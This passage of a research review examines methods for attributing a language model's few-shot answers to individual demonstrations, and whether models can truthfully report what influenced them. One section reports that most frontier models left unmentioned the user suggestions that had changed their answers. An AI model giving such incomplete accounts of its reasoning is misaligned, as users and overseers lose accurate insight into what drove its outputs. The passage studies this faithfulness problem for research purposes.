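| Correlation with removal | TabDPT | – | 0.91 | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with removal | TabICLv2 | – | 0.65 | – | −0.11 | 0.67 |
| Detection of bad labels (AUC) | TabDPT | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Detection of bad labels (AUC) | TabICLv2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | – | 0.37 | 0.89 |

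TICDA needed less than three seconds, while DemoShapley and removing one row at a time took hundreds of times as long or more. DETAIL was as fast as TICDA, but its scores were unrelated to the effects of removing rows and detected bad labels no better than chance. Since TICDA and DETAIL are so similar, the difference in their results presumably comes from details such as the λβ terms, the strength of the penalty or the choice of layer. DETAIL's success on text therefore does not mean that the general method is reliable.

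TICDA's success does not transfer to few-shot prompts either. It also keeps the representations fixed. Benihaddadene and colleagues justify this by showing that removing one of 4,096 rows changes the representations by only about 0.5%. This change shrinks as the number of rows grows, so it could be much larger in a prompt with ten demonstrations.

### Why better selection is different evidence

Most of these tests measure whether a score helps improve prompts or detect bad labels. Ye and colleagues test whether a score identifies the one demonstration that determines the rule in a particular prompt, and a method can pass either kind of test and fail the other.

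Selection can succeed even when the individual scores are unreliable. In an extreme case from robotics, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, studied a robot controller that retrieves recorded demonstrations while it works. For each task, they ran the controller with 60 random sets of five demonstrations and used a regression to estimate each demonstration's value. When they calculated the values twice from separate halves of the starting positions, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.14. Yet across 19 tasks, the controller succeeded in 66.4% of attempts with the five highest-scoring demonstrations and 43.8% with the five lowest-scoring. Choosing five at a time averages out much of the error, so a ranking can improve the whole set even though its top-ranked demonstration, on which attribution accuracy depends, is unreliable.

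A useful score may also describe the demonstrations more than the model. Zhou and colleagues calculated scores with Vicuna-7b and used them to select demonstrations for GPT-3.5, which raised accuracy by an average of 17.9 percentage points over random selection. Because the scores came from Vicuna's internal states, they cannot describe what GPT-3.5 did. They probably identified clear, correctly labelled demonstrations, which would help almost any model.

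Detecting bad labels can conflict with finding the decisive demonstration. A mislabelled demonstration stands out because it breaks the pattern in the others, and so does the decisive demonstration in an ambiguous prompt. If "like" always goes with a city in the other lines, "like cats → True" looks like an exception, although its label is correct. In the two-number example, TICDA's formula gives the decisive demonstration about 250 times the self-influence of any ambiguous line, so a user who removed the line with the highest self-influence as a suspected error would delete the only one that determines the rule.

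## Can a model say which demonstration it used?

A user can ask the model which demonstration mattered instead of computing scores. This takes one extra run and needs no access to the model's weights. Ye and colleagues used this kind of self-report as one of their baselines and called it "self-answer".

The researchers numbered the ten demonstrations from 0 to 9 and left the target question's output blank. Below the question, they asked the model for the single most helpful example for determining the answer, and stated the correct answer. The prompt ended just before the example's number, so the model only had to supply that number. The model's report was correct if it named the decisive demonstration.

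In this format, the line labels and outputs in ASSOCIATIVE-RECALL are both digits, so a model could mistakenly repeat its answer instead of giving the label of the matching line. In the printed example, the correct answer is 6 and the matching line is number 0. A model that repeated the 6 would name line 6, which pairs "at" with 0.

### Results by model size and prompt length

Self-reports became more accurate as models grew, while the gradient methods tended to get worse. Self-reports improved much more on ASSOCIATIVE-RECALL and LINEAR-OR-DISTINCT than on the other tasks.

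Longer prompts, by contrast, made self-reports less accurate on every task, while the gradient methods mostly kept their accuracy. The table shows the drop in self-report accuracy, in percentage points, as prompts grew from 10 to 100 demonstrations, as reported in the paper's earlier draft.

| Task | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSOCIATIVE-RECALL | 16 | 90 | 29 | 49 |
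| LINEAR-OR-DISTINCT | 9 | 33 | 9 | 14 |
| ADD-OR-MULTIPLY | 8 | 6 | 37 | 15 |
| VERB-OBJECT | 10 | 14 | 15 | 43 |
| TENSE-ARTICLE | 9 | 9 | 10 | 44 |
| POS-TITLE | 9 | 7 | 9 | 18 |

A model that named demonstrations at random would lose 9 points, because chance falls from 10% to 1%. In 11 of the 24 combinations the loss was 10 points or less, so these models may have been guessing even on the shorter prompts. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so a model's accuracy on the shorter prompts must have been at least as large as its loss. Gemma-2-9B must therefore have been right at least 90% of the time on ASSOCIATIVE-RECALL. Llama-2-13B must have been right at least 43% of the time on VERB-OBJECT and TENSE-ARTICLE, so self-reports were of some use on the linguistic tasks.

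These results probably understate what models can do. Ye and colleagues did not try to optimise the self-report set-up, since they mainly wanted to know whether larger models did better. They also used models without instruction tuning, so a wrong number can mean that the model misunderstood the request. They acknowledge that instruction-tuned models might do better.

### Solving the puzzle afresh

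A correct number is also hard to interpret. The question in the prompt, which example is most helpful for determining the answer, is about evidence. A person or a different model could answer it by comparing the lines, without seeing the original model's output.

The model does not answer the target question in this run either, because the prompt supplies the answer. Its internal states at the end of the question may still contain its own prediction, but it can pass the test without using them, by solving the puzzle from scratch and naming the demonstration that a good reasoner would name.

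When a model follows a default rule, solving the puzzle afresh gives a different result from reporting which demonstrations affected its answer. For example, a model that defaults to the verb rule in VERB-OBJECT answers False for "love Rome" with or without the line "like cats → True". A good puzzle-solver would still name that line, but a model that accurately reported the effect of removing each line would say that no single removal changed its answer.

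If the default is right in half of the prompts, a perfect puzzle-solver scores 100% on this test, while a perfect reporter of removal effects scores only 55%, the rate predicted earlier for erasure. The better self-reports of larger models may therefore come from better reasoning about the prompt. ASSOCIATIVE-RECALL cannot separate the two explanations, because the line a puzzle-solver would name is also the line the model must have taken its answer from.

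### Scoring reports against the model's own behaviour

To test reporting separately, a researcher needs to know what influenced each answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) found this out by asking models the same question with and without an added piece of information. The addition was typically a user's remark that the answer is probably X, but some were retrieved passages, search tool results or another AI's answers. None were solved examples.

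For each piece, one answer was sampled with the piece in the prompt and four without it. Let c be the number of those four that match the answer the piece supports.

- **Influential:** the model gives the supported answer when the piece is present, and c is 0 or 1.
- **Non-influential:** the model gives a different answer when the piece is present, or c is 3 or 4.

They left out the remaining cases. The model had to end each response with a line saying what it had relied on, or "none". Their measure of success is

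balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential pieces credited + share of non-influential pieces not credited).

A model that always credits the piece, never credits it, or does so at random scores 0.50.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions with user suggestions. Most usually didn't mention that a suggestion had influenced them. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, credited only 10% of the suggestions that had changed its answer. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of these, but also 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 did best, crediting 55% of the suggestions that had changed its answer and 23% of those that hadn't.

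Zhou and colleagues propose CREDIT, a training method that fine-tunes a model on its own responses. The reasoning and answer are kept, and only the last line is changed, so that it names the piece if the piece was influential and reads "none" otherwise. The table compares CREDIT with other approaches for Qwen3-8B, on user suggestions for 105 test questions.

| Approach | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions left out | Non-influential suggestions credited |
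|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Instruction to name only what changed the answer | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| Training to admit influence in the reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| CREDIT with shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

With shuffled labels, the model learned the format of the last line but not when to name a suggestion, so the improvement must come from the correct labels. The model trained to admit influence in its reasoning did so fairly accurately, scoring 0.74, but it still wrote "none" on its final line. CREDIT raised the scores of three other open models to between 0.85 and 0.90. On the 1,708 questions, which include a dataset absent from training, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.79, still well above every frontier model.

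### Agreement and dependence

A simple rule does well on this test without any report from the model. The rule credits the suggestion whenever the model's answer matches it. For wrong suggestions, it scores 0.94 to 0.99, because a model rarely gives the same wrong answer without the suggestion.

Correct suggestions are harder because the model may have known the answer anyway. In these cases, the rule scores only 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen models, while CREDIT scores 0.72 to 0.83. These cases resemble few-shot prompts in which the decisive demonstration supports the default rule.

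Even after training, Qwen3-8B often identified pieces as influential just because its answer agreed with them. It made this error for 19% of the non-influential pieces that its answer agreed with, but only 0.4% of those it didn't. An annotator reviewed a sample of 50 pieces wrongly identified as influential and found that in 48 cases the model would have given the same answer anyway.

Results are weaker for prompts with several pieces of information, which are closer to few-shot prompts. With two pieces that supported different answers, CREDIT raised balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.75 for Qwen3-8B, but crediting whichever piece matched the answer scored 0.84. Zhou and colleagues tested at most three pieces, whereas a few-shot prompt may contain a hundred demonstrations.

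The skill also may not carry over to demonstrations. Training Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone lowered its score for reporting the influence of tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on all four types helped with some new types, but barely helped with notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message.

Unlike all of these, demonstrations do not state an answer to the target question. "Like cats → True" supports False for "love Rome" only together with another line, so the definition of influence would need to change. A researcher could instead record whether removing or relabelling the line changes the answer. The two interventions would often give different influence labels, and a model could learn to report either.

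### Other ways to teach self-reports

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the model's decision changed (I = 1 if so) and whether its explanation mentioned the insertion (M = 1 if so). They used reinforcement learning to reward the model whenever I and M were equal. The correlation between I and M rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a dataset held out of training.

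They also trained models with ordinary supervised learning to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned to do this well, and the correlation between predicted and actual influence was above 0.66. But when the same models explained their decisions, they still struggled to mention the insertions that had mattered. This suggests that a model may be able to detect an influence even when it fails to report it, as does the gap that Zhou and colleagues found between reasoning and final line. The results depend on how and where the question is asked, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the single prompt that Ye and colleagues used.

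Zhou and colleagues tried the same reward and got only 0.51. They draw no conclusion about the method because they left out parts of it, including the balancing of influential and non-influential cases. About 79% of their training responses were non-influential, so a model could get most of the reward by never crediting anything.

Erasure can also supply the training labels. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses erasure to estimate which word most influenced a classification, then trains the model to name that word. For a sentence about hating to wake up early, the target word is "hate". A model trained this way can at best reproduce the erasure scores. If the same method were applied to few-shot prompts, the model would learn not to name the decisive demonstration whenever the default rule already gave the right answer.

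### Does a model have special access to itself?

A model can accurately report what influenced its answer without introspecting. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier that used only the question and the suggested answer. Among answers that agreed with the suggestion, it predicted whether the suggestion had influenced them with an AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the model's own statement raised the AUC to 0.87, so the statement contained further information, but much of the influence was predictable from the question and suggestion alone. The researchers claim accurate reporting but not introspection.

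Comparing models gives more direct evidence. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to explain one fixed target model. One task was to predict whether the target's answer would change if a hint were removed from its prompt, and what the new answer would be. A copy of the target generally did better than other models, including more capable ones, which suggests that explaining the target takes more than reasoning about the text. The same pattern appeared in two tasks about the target's internal states.

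The advantage may depend more on similarity than on self-knowledge. When the task was to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B represent, a copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100. Its close relatives Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 77.0 and 77.1, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A copy could also predict the effect of removing a hint by working out how it would answer without one. Because it shares the target model's default behavior, its prediction would usually be good, and better than one made by solving the puzzle afresh, but it would not be a record of the original computation.

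Few-shot prompts with one decisive demonstration would allow a sharper test. A researcher could give the same prompt to two models with opposite default rules, chosen so that removing the decisive demonstration would change only one model's answer. The researcher would then ask each model whether that demonstration changed its answer. If both gave the same reply, they would be judging the prompt rather than reporting their own behaviour. Reasoning about the evidence in the prompt could not by itself explain replies that matched each model's own behaviour.

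## What does attribution accuracy show about what the model uses?

Attribution accuracy measures how often a method's first choice matches an answer key, and the answer key comes from the prompt, not from the model. Treating it as a measure of faithfulness takes an argument like this one:

1. Without the decisive demonstration, the prompt does not settle the rule.
2. The model answered correctly, so it must have used that demonstration.
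3. A faithful method gives the highest score to the demonstration the model used most.
4. A method that ranks another demonstration first has therefore described the model incorrectly.

Ye and colleagues do not set out these steps, but their design relies on them.

### From the prompt to the model

The claim about the prompt is the best supported, because only the decisive demonstration's output shows which rule applies. But a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used this demonstration, since Gemma-2-2B's default rule gave the right answer on about half of the prompts.

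A model fine-tuned on few-shot prompts may not learn the rule from the demonstrations. Min and colleagues found that models specially trained to learn from demonstrations relied almost exclusively on simpler features such as the format. In Ye and colleagues' tasks, a model that knew only the format would be right about half the time, so accuracy near 100% rules out the possibility that the model used only the format.

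It is less clear that the decisive demonstration should rank first. A model that has to compare it with an ambiguous demonstration uses both. Ye and colleagues argue that the models cannot solve the tasks from the decisive demonstration alone, because their accuracy without demonstrations is at or below chance, but those prompts left out the decisive demonstration too. A better test would give the model only the decisive demonstration and the target question. If it answered correctly, there would be good reason to require that demonstration to rank first. If it failed, an attribution that ranked an ambiguous demonstration slightly higher would not necessarily be wrong.

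### Four cases

Suppose a model needs the decisive demonstration on a prompt if removing it makes the answer wrong. There are then four possible results.

| | The model needed the decisive demonstration | The model did not need it |
|---|---|---|
| **The method ranks it first** | Scored as correct, and matches the effect of removal | Scored as correct, but overstates the effect of removal |
| **The method ranks another first** | Scored as an error, and misses a real influence | Scored as an error, but may describe the model correctly |

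Attribution accuracy is the sum of the two cells in the top row. The invented figures below show how much information this sum can lose. Three methods each explain 360 prompts, and the model needed the decisive demonstration in 180 of them.

| Method | Ranked first when needed | Ranked first when not needed | Attribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the effect of removal | 171 of 180 | 18 of 180 | 52.5% |
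| Succeeds equally often either way | 95 of 180 | 94 of 180 | 52.5% |
| Always picks the unusual line | 180 of 180 | 180 of 180 | 100% |

The first two methods have the same accuracy, but only the first distinguishes prompts in which the model needed the demonstration from those in which it didn't. The third has perfect accuracy but gives no information about the model.

A method like the third is easy to write for the published templates. In VERB-OBJECT, the ambiguous lines pair "like" with cities and "love" with animals, and only the decisive line pairs "like" with an animal. A short program could count these pairings and select the line with the rarest one, without running a language model. In ADD-OR-MULTIPLY, it could select the longest line. Comparison with the edit-distance baseline does not rule out this kind of shortcut, because edit distance compares each demonstration with the target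 question and not with the other demonstrations. An attribution method could therefore beat the baseline by responding to whatever is unusual in the prompt. It could also succeed on some prompts by favoring one position.

Reporting accuracy separately for the two columns would expose such methods and take little extra computation, since erasure already records the answer's probability without each demonstration. But the division into columns depends on how need is defined. If a model needs a demonstration whenever replacing its label changes the answer, the fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B needed the decisive demonstration in nearly every prompt, and far fewer misses would count as correct descriptions.

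### How label tokens gather information

Ye and colleagues suggest that explaining a model's inductive reasoning may require looking at its internals as well as its input. Several studies have traced how information from the demonstrations reaches the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, on four text classification datasets. They scored each link from position j to position i in a layer by

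I(i, j) = |Σₕ Aₕ(i, j) · ∂L/∂Aₕ(i, j)|,

where Aₕ(i, j) is the attention that head h at position i pays to position j, and L is the loss on the correct answer. This resembles input × gradient, but applies to attention weights instead of embeddings. In the early layers, the links from a demonstration's text to its label had high scores. In the later layers, the links from the labels to the end of the prompt dominated.

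They then tested this pattern by stopping the labels from attending to earlier text. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' outputs considerably, but doing it in the last five layers had almost no effect. Isolating random non-label words also had almost no effect.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the demonstrations with stored internal states for only the label and formatting words, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". GPT2-XL gave the same answer as with the full prompt in 79% of cases, and GPT-J in 89%. With only the text of those words, agreement fell to 51% and 53%, so the stored states contained more than the labels. GPT-J also kept useful information in other places, since the best of 20 random sets of other words reached 71% agreement.

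Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, found that about 5% of the attention heads in Mistral-7B apply what the demonstrations teach to a new question. These heads attend mainly to the demonstrations' labels, especially those that match the new question. When they switched the heads' attention between labels of different classes, performance fell by 90%. This may help explain why the attention baseline did poorly in Ye and colleagues' test, which included Mistral-7B, because adding up attention weights without identifying these heads mixes their weights with those of many heads that have little to do with the task.

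### A circuit with other routes around it

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, describe a circuit, meaning a set of connections that together perform a task. It has three steps:

1. The model gathers the meaning of each input text in the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:".
2. It copies this information into the label token, which then represents both the text and the label.
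3. The last token of the prompt finds the labels whose texts resemble the target question and copies information from them.

A test of the circuit compared the damage from cutting its connections in every layer of Llama 3 8B with the damage from cutting the same number of random connections. The model's accuracy was 68.6% with four demonstrations and 50.7% with none.

| Connection cut | Change in accuracy (points) | Change with random cuts (points) |
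|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to the token before its label | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| Target question to the last token | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Token before the label to the label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Labels to the last token | −10.2 | −0.1 |

All four connections mattered, but they do not account for the demonstrations' whole effect. Cutting the link from the labels to the last token left accuracy at 58.3%, still well above the 50.7% without demonstrations, and Cho and colleagues conclude that information also takes other routes. Cutting the first connection lowered accuracy to 38%, which is worse than having no demonstrations, so some of the damage must come from disrupting the model's processing and not just from removing information.

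Copying labels from similar examples cannot fully explain correct answers on Ye and colleagues' tasks. The ambiguous line "love dogs → False" is more similar to "love Rome" than the decisive line "like cats → True" is. A model that only copied labels from similar lines would give the same answer whichever rule the decisive line supported, so it would be wrong under at least one of the rules.

### When demonstrations change one another

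The closest evidence on ambiguous prompts from inside a model comes from Gemma-2-2B, one of the models that Ye and colleagues used, though without their fine-tuning. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information flows through the model on five simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They disrupted a connection by replacing the information it carried with information from a prompt of random words. If the model still answered correctly with most connections disrupted, the remaining ones were sufficient.

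The first test covered the simplest possibility, that the model processes each demonstration separately and combines the results only at the end. With ten demonstrations, the connections needed for this kept 93% accuracy at putting verbs into the past tense, compared with 99% for the full model. But on the capitals task, accuracy dropped from 88% to 41%, and adding connections from each demonstration to the next raised it to 80%. The model therefore first interprets the demonstrations in light of one another and then combines them.

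The researchers made the past-tense task ambiguous with verbs such as "put", whose present and past forms are identical. The pair "put → put" fits both the past-tense rule and a rule that copies the input. When seven of the ten demonstrations were of this kind, the full model was still 95% accurate, but processing the demonstrations separately gave only 56%. Most of the wrong answers copied the input. A larger set of connections between demonstrations, including some that passed through the separators, restored accuracy to about 90%.

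They used this larger set to test which demonstrations carried the rule to the last token of the prompt. They replaced the information that this token received from one kind of demonstration with information from a prompt containing only ambiguous or only unambiguous pairs.

| Demonstrations whose information they replaced | Source of the new information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
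| Ambiguous | Only ambiguous pairs | 90% |
| Ambiguous | Only unambiguous pairs | 94% |
| Unambiguous | Only ambiguous pairs | 2% |
| Unambiguous | Only unambiguous pairs | 46% |

The drop to 2% supports the answer key that Ye and colleagues use. The last token got the rule from the unambiguous demonstrations, so an attribution that selects one of them matches what the model uses internally. The drop to 46% is more surprising, because the new information still came from valid past-tense pairs, though it carried no trace of the ambiguous ones. Bakalova and colleagues conclude that the model changes its representation of an unambiguous demonstration when ambiguous ones are present, and that this change lets it override the copying rule.

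The ambiguous demonstrations therefore affected the answer by changing how the model represented the others. A single score per demonstration cannot show this joint effect. The test also had three unambiguous demonstrations instead of the one in Ye and colleagues' prompts, so no single one was decisive. With only 100 questions, the standard error is up to 5 percentage points, but the main differences are far larger.

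Bakalova and colleagues disagree with Cho and colleagues about whether the last token attends more to demonstrations that are similar to the question. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the signals that determine what the last token attends to with signals from other valid prompts, accuracy barely changed on any of the five tasks, so the last token evidently did not attend more to the most similar demonstrations. Cho and colleagues studied text classification in other models, so both accounts may be right for their own tasks.

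On one task, matching people with their sports, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy when the information came from mismatched pairs. It needed the pairs to show that the inputs were people and the outputs were sports, but not which person played which sport. In such a task, the model uses the demonstrations, but no single one is decisive.

### What attention and gradients count

If information moves between demonstrations, attention from the last token can give the wrong impression of where it came from. Suppose this token gives a weight of 0.1 to an early demonstration A and 0.9 to a later demonstration B. By then, B's internal state is a mixture of 0.2 parts B and 0.8 parts A. Adding up the routes gives

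- **Influence of A:** 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82
- **Influence of B:** 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

Attention from the last token ranks B first, although most of the information came from A. The gradient at the input embeddings ranks A first because the chain rule adds up the effects of every route from A to the answer. Information that moves within a demonstration, such as from its text to its label, doesn't cause this kind of misranking if the researcher adds up the scores of all the demonstration's tokens.

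In the ambiguous past-tense prompts, attention from the last token would probably understate the role of the ambiguous demonstrations, because their effect passed through the other demonstrations. Attention would be a worse guide to the decisive demonstration if ambiguous demonstrations picked up the rule from unambiguous ones and passed it on. Bakalova and colleagues considered this possibility but found that the answer did not depend on it.

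The gradient includes every route, but it measures only the effect of tiny changes. If a model applies its default rule unless a demonstration clearly contradicts it, slightly shifting a demonstration's embedding may barely change the answer, even though changing its label would reverse it. Routes with opposite effects can also cancel out in the gradient.

### Reading scores without an answer key

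Scores are harder to interpret when no demonstration is known to be decisive. *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning with Contrastive Demonstrations and Saliency Maps*, a workshop paper, compares scores for original and altered prompts. It reports that flipping the demonstrations' labels changed the scores significantly, and more noticeably in larger models. In sentiment analysis, replacing emotional words with neutral ones had less effect.

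One explanation is that larger models rely more on what the labels mean, which would fit the evidence that some of them follow flipped labels. But the scores could also change because the model detects a conflict between a text and its label, even if the label doesn't affect its answer. Or they could change because "negative" and "positive" have different embeddings and therefore different gradients. A control could replace "positive" with another suitable label, such as "favourable". If the scores changed just as much, the flipped meaning would not be the cause. The researcher would also need to check whether the model's answers changed, since Min and colleagues found that random labels often have little effect on accuracy.

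The result also depends on what a researcher measures. Cho and colleagues counted the attention heads that copy information from a text into its label, and found almost the same number whether the labels were right or wrong. This copying seems insensitive to whether the label is correct, even if other scores change considerably.

Scores that rise towards the end of a prompt are similarly ambiguous. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) found that, in a task that requires knowledge, the link from a demonstration's answer to the end of the prompt scored higher for later demonstrations, and suggests that these may provide more information. Alternatively, a later answer token may have already gathered information from earlier demonstrations, so its high score partly reflects their content.

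### Faithfulness and human judgement

An answer key based on what a careful reader would choose risks measuring plausibility. *ICE* tests how closely plausibility and faithfulness are related in ordinary text. It takes the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores, removes the rest, and measures how much of the model's original prediction survives:

retention = (s_kept − s_empty) / (s_full − s_empty),

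where s is the prediction's score with the selected tokens, no tokens or the full text. In the study's example, a model calls a film review positive with a score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 with only the selected words and 0.50 with none, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 79%. The test then repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size. If the selected words beat 46 of them, their win rate is 92%.

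For three models, the study compared win rates on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, with how closely the selected words matched those that people had marked as reasons. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model, so explanations that matched people's choices more closely were no more faithful by this measure.

A weakness of this measure is that its result depends on how researchers remove the other words. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the words with the highest attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% when the researchers deleted the rest, but 42.6% when they replaced the rest with text from other examples. For Qwen 2.5, the two rates were almost equal, at 77.3% and 77.5%. Because the measure can change this much, it may hide some relationship with human judgement.

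The study also reports that 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method did worse than random words under deletion. Most of these scored close to the 50% expected by chance, and only two scored below 40%, so the result is better evidence that many attributions were uninformative than that they were misleading.

The lack of correlation does not necessarily extend to attribution accuracy. People marked the e-SNLI words without reference to any model, whereas Ye and colleagues chose a demonstration that their models must generally use to be accurate under both rules. But their answer key is the same for every model and attribution method, even when a model stops needing the demonstration.

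Researchers could adapt the comparison with random choices to demonstrations. If a prompt has ten demonstrations, they could remove or relabel each in turn, rank them by how much this affects the answer, and see where the method's first choice falls. This would test the method against the model's behaviour without anyone having to know in advance which demonstration is decisive.

### What a single high score means

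Some demonstration always has the highest score, even if all ten are interchangeable or the model ignores them. Erasure gives the top score to the demonstration whose removal hurts the answer most, and the gradient norm gives it to the one the answer is most sensitive to.

To conclude that the top-ranked demonstration taught the model the rule, a user needs to estimate how often prompts contain a decisive demonstration. If one in five of the user's prompts contains one, and the method ranks it first half the time, the top-ranked demonstration is decisive in only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of prompts. The 50% accuracy from an artificial test applies only when the user already knows that a decisive demonstration is present.

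A high score is still a good reason to test a demonstration. The user can change its label and run the prompt again. If the answer changes to the one the new label supports, the model's answer depends on that label. If the answer stays the same, the other demonstrations or the model's default answer may outweigh the change. The user should then relabel each of the other demonstrations in the same way. If several of them also change the answer, the top-ranked one was influential but not decisive.
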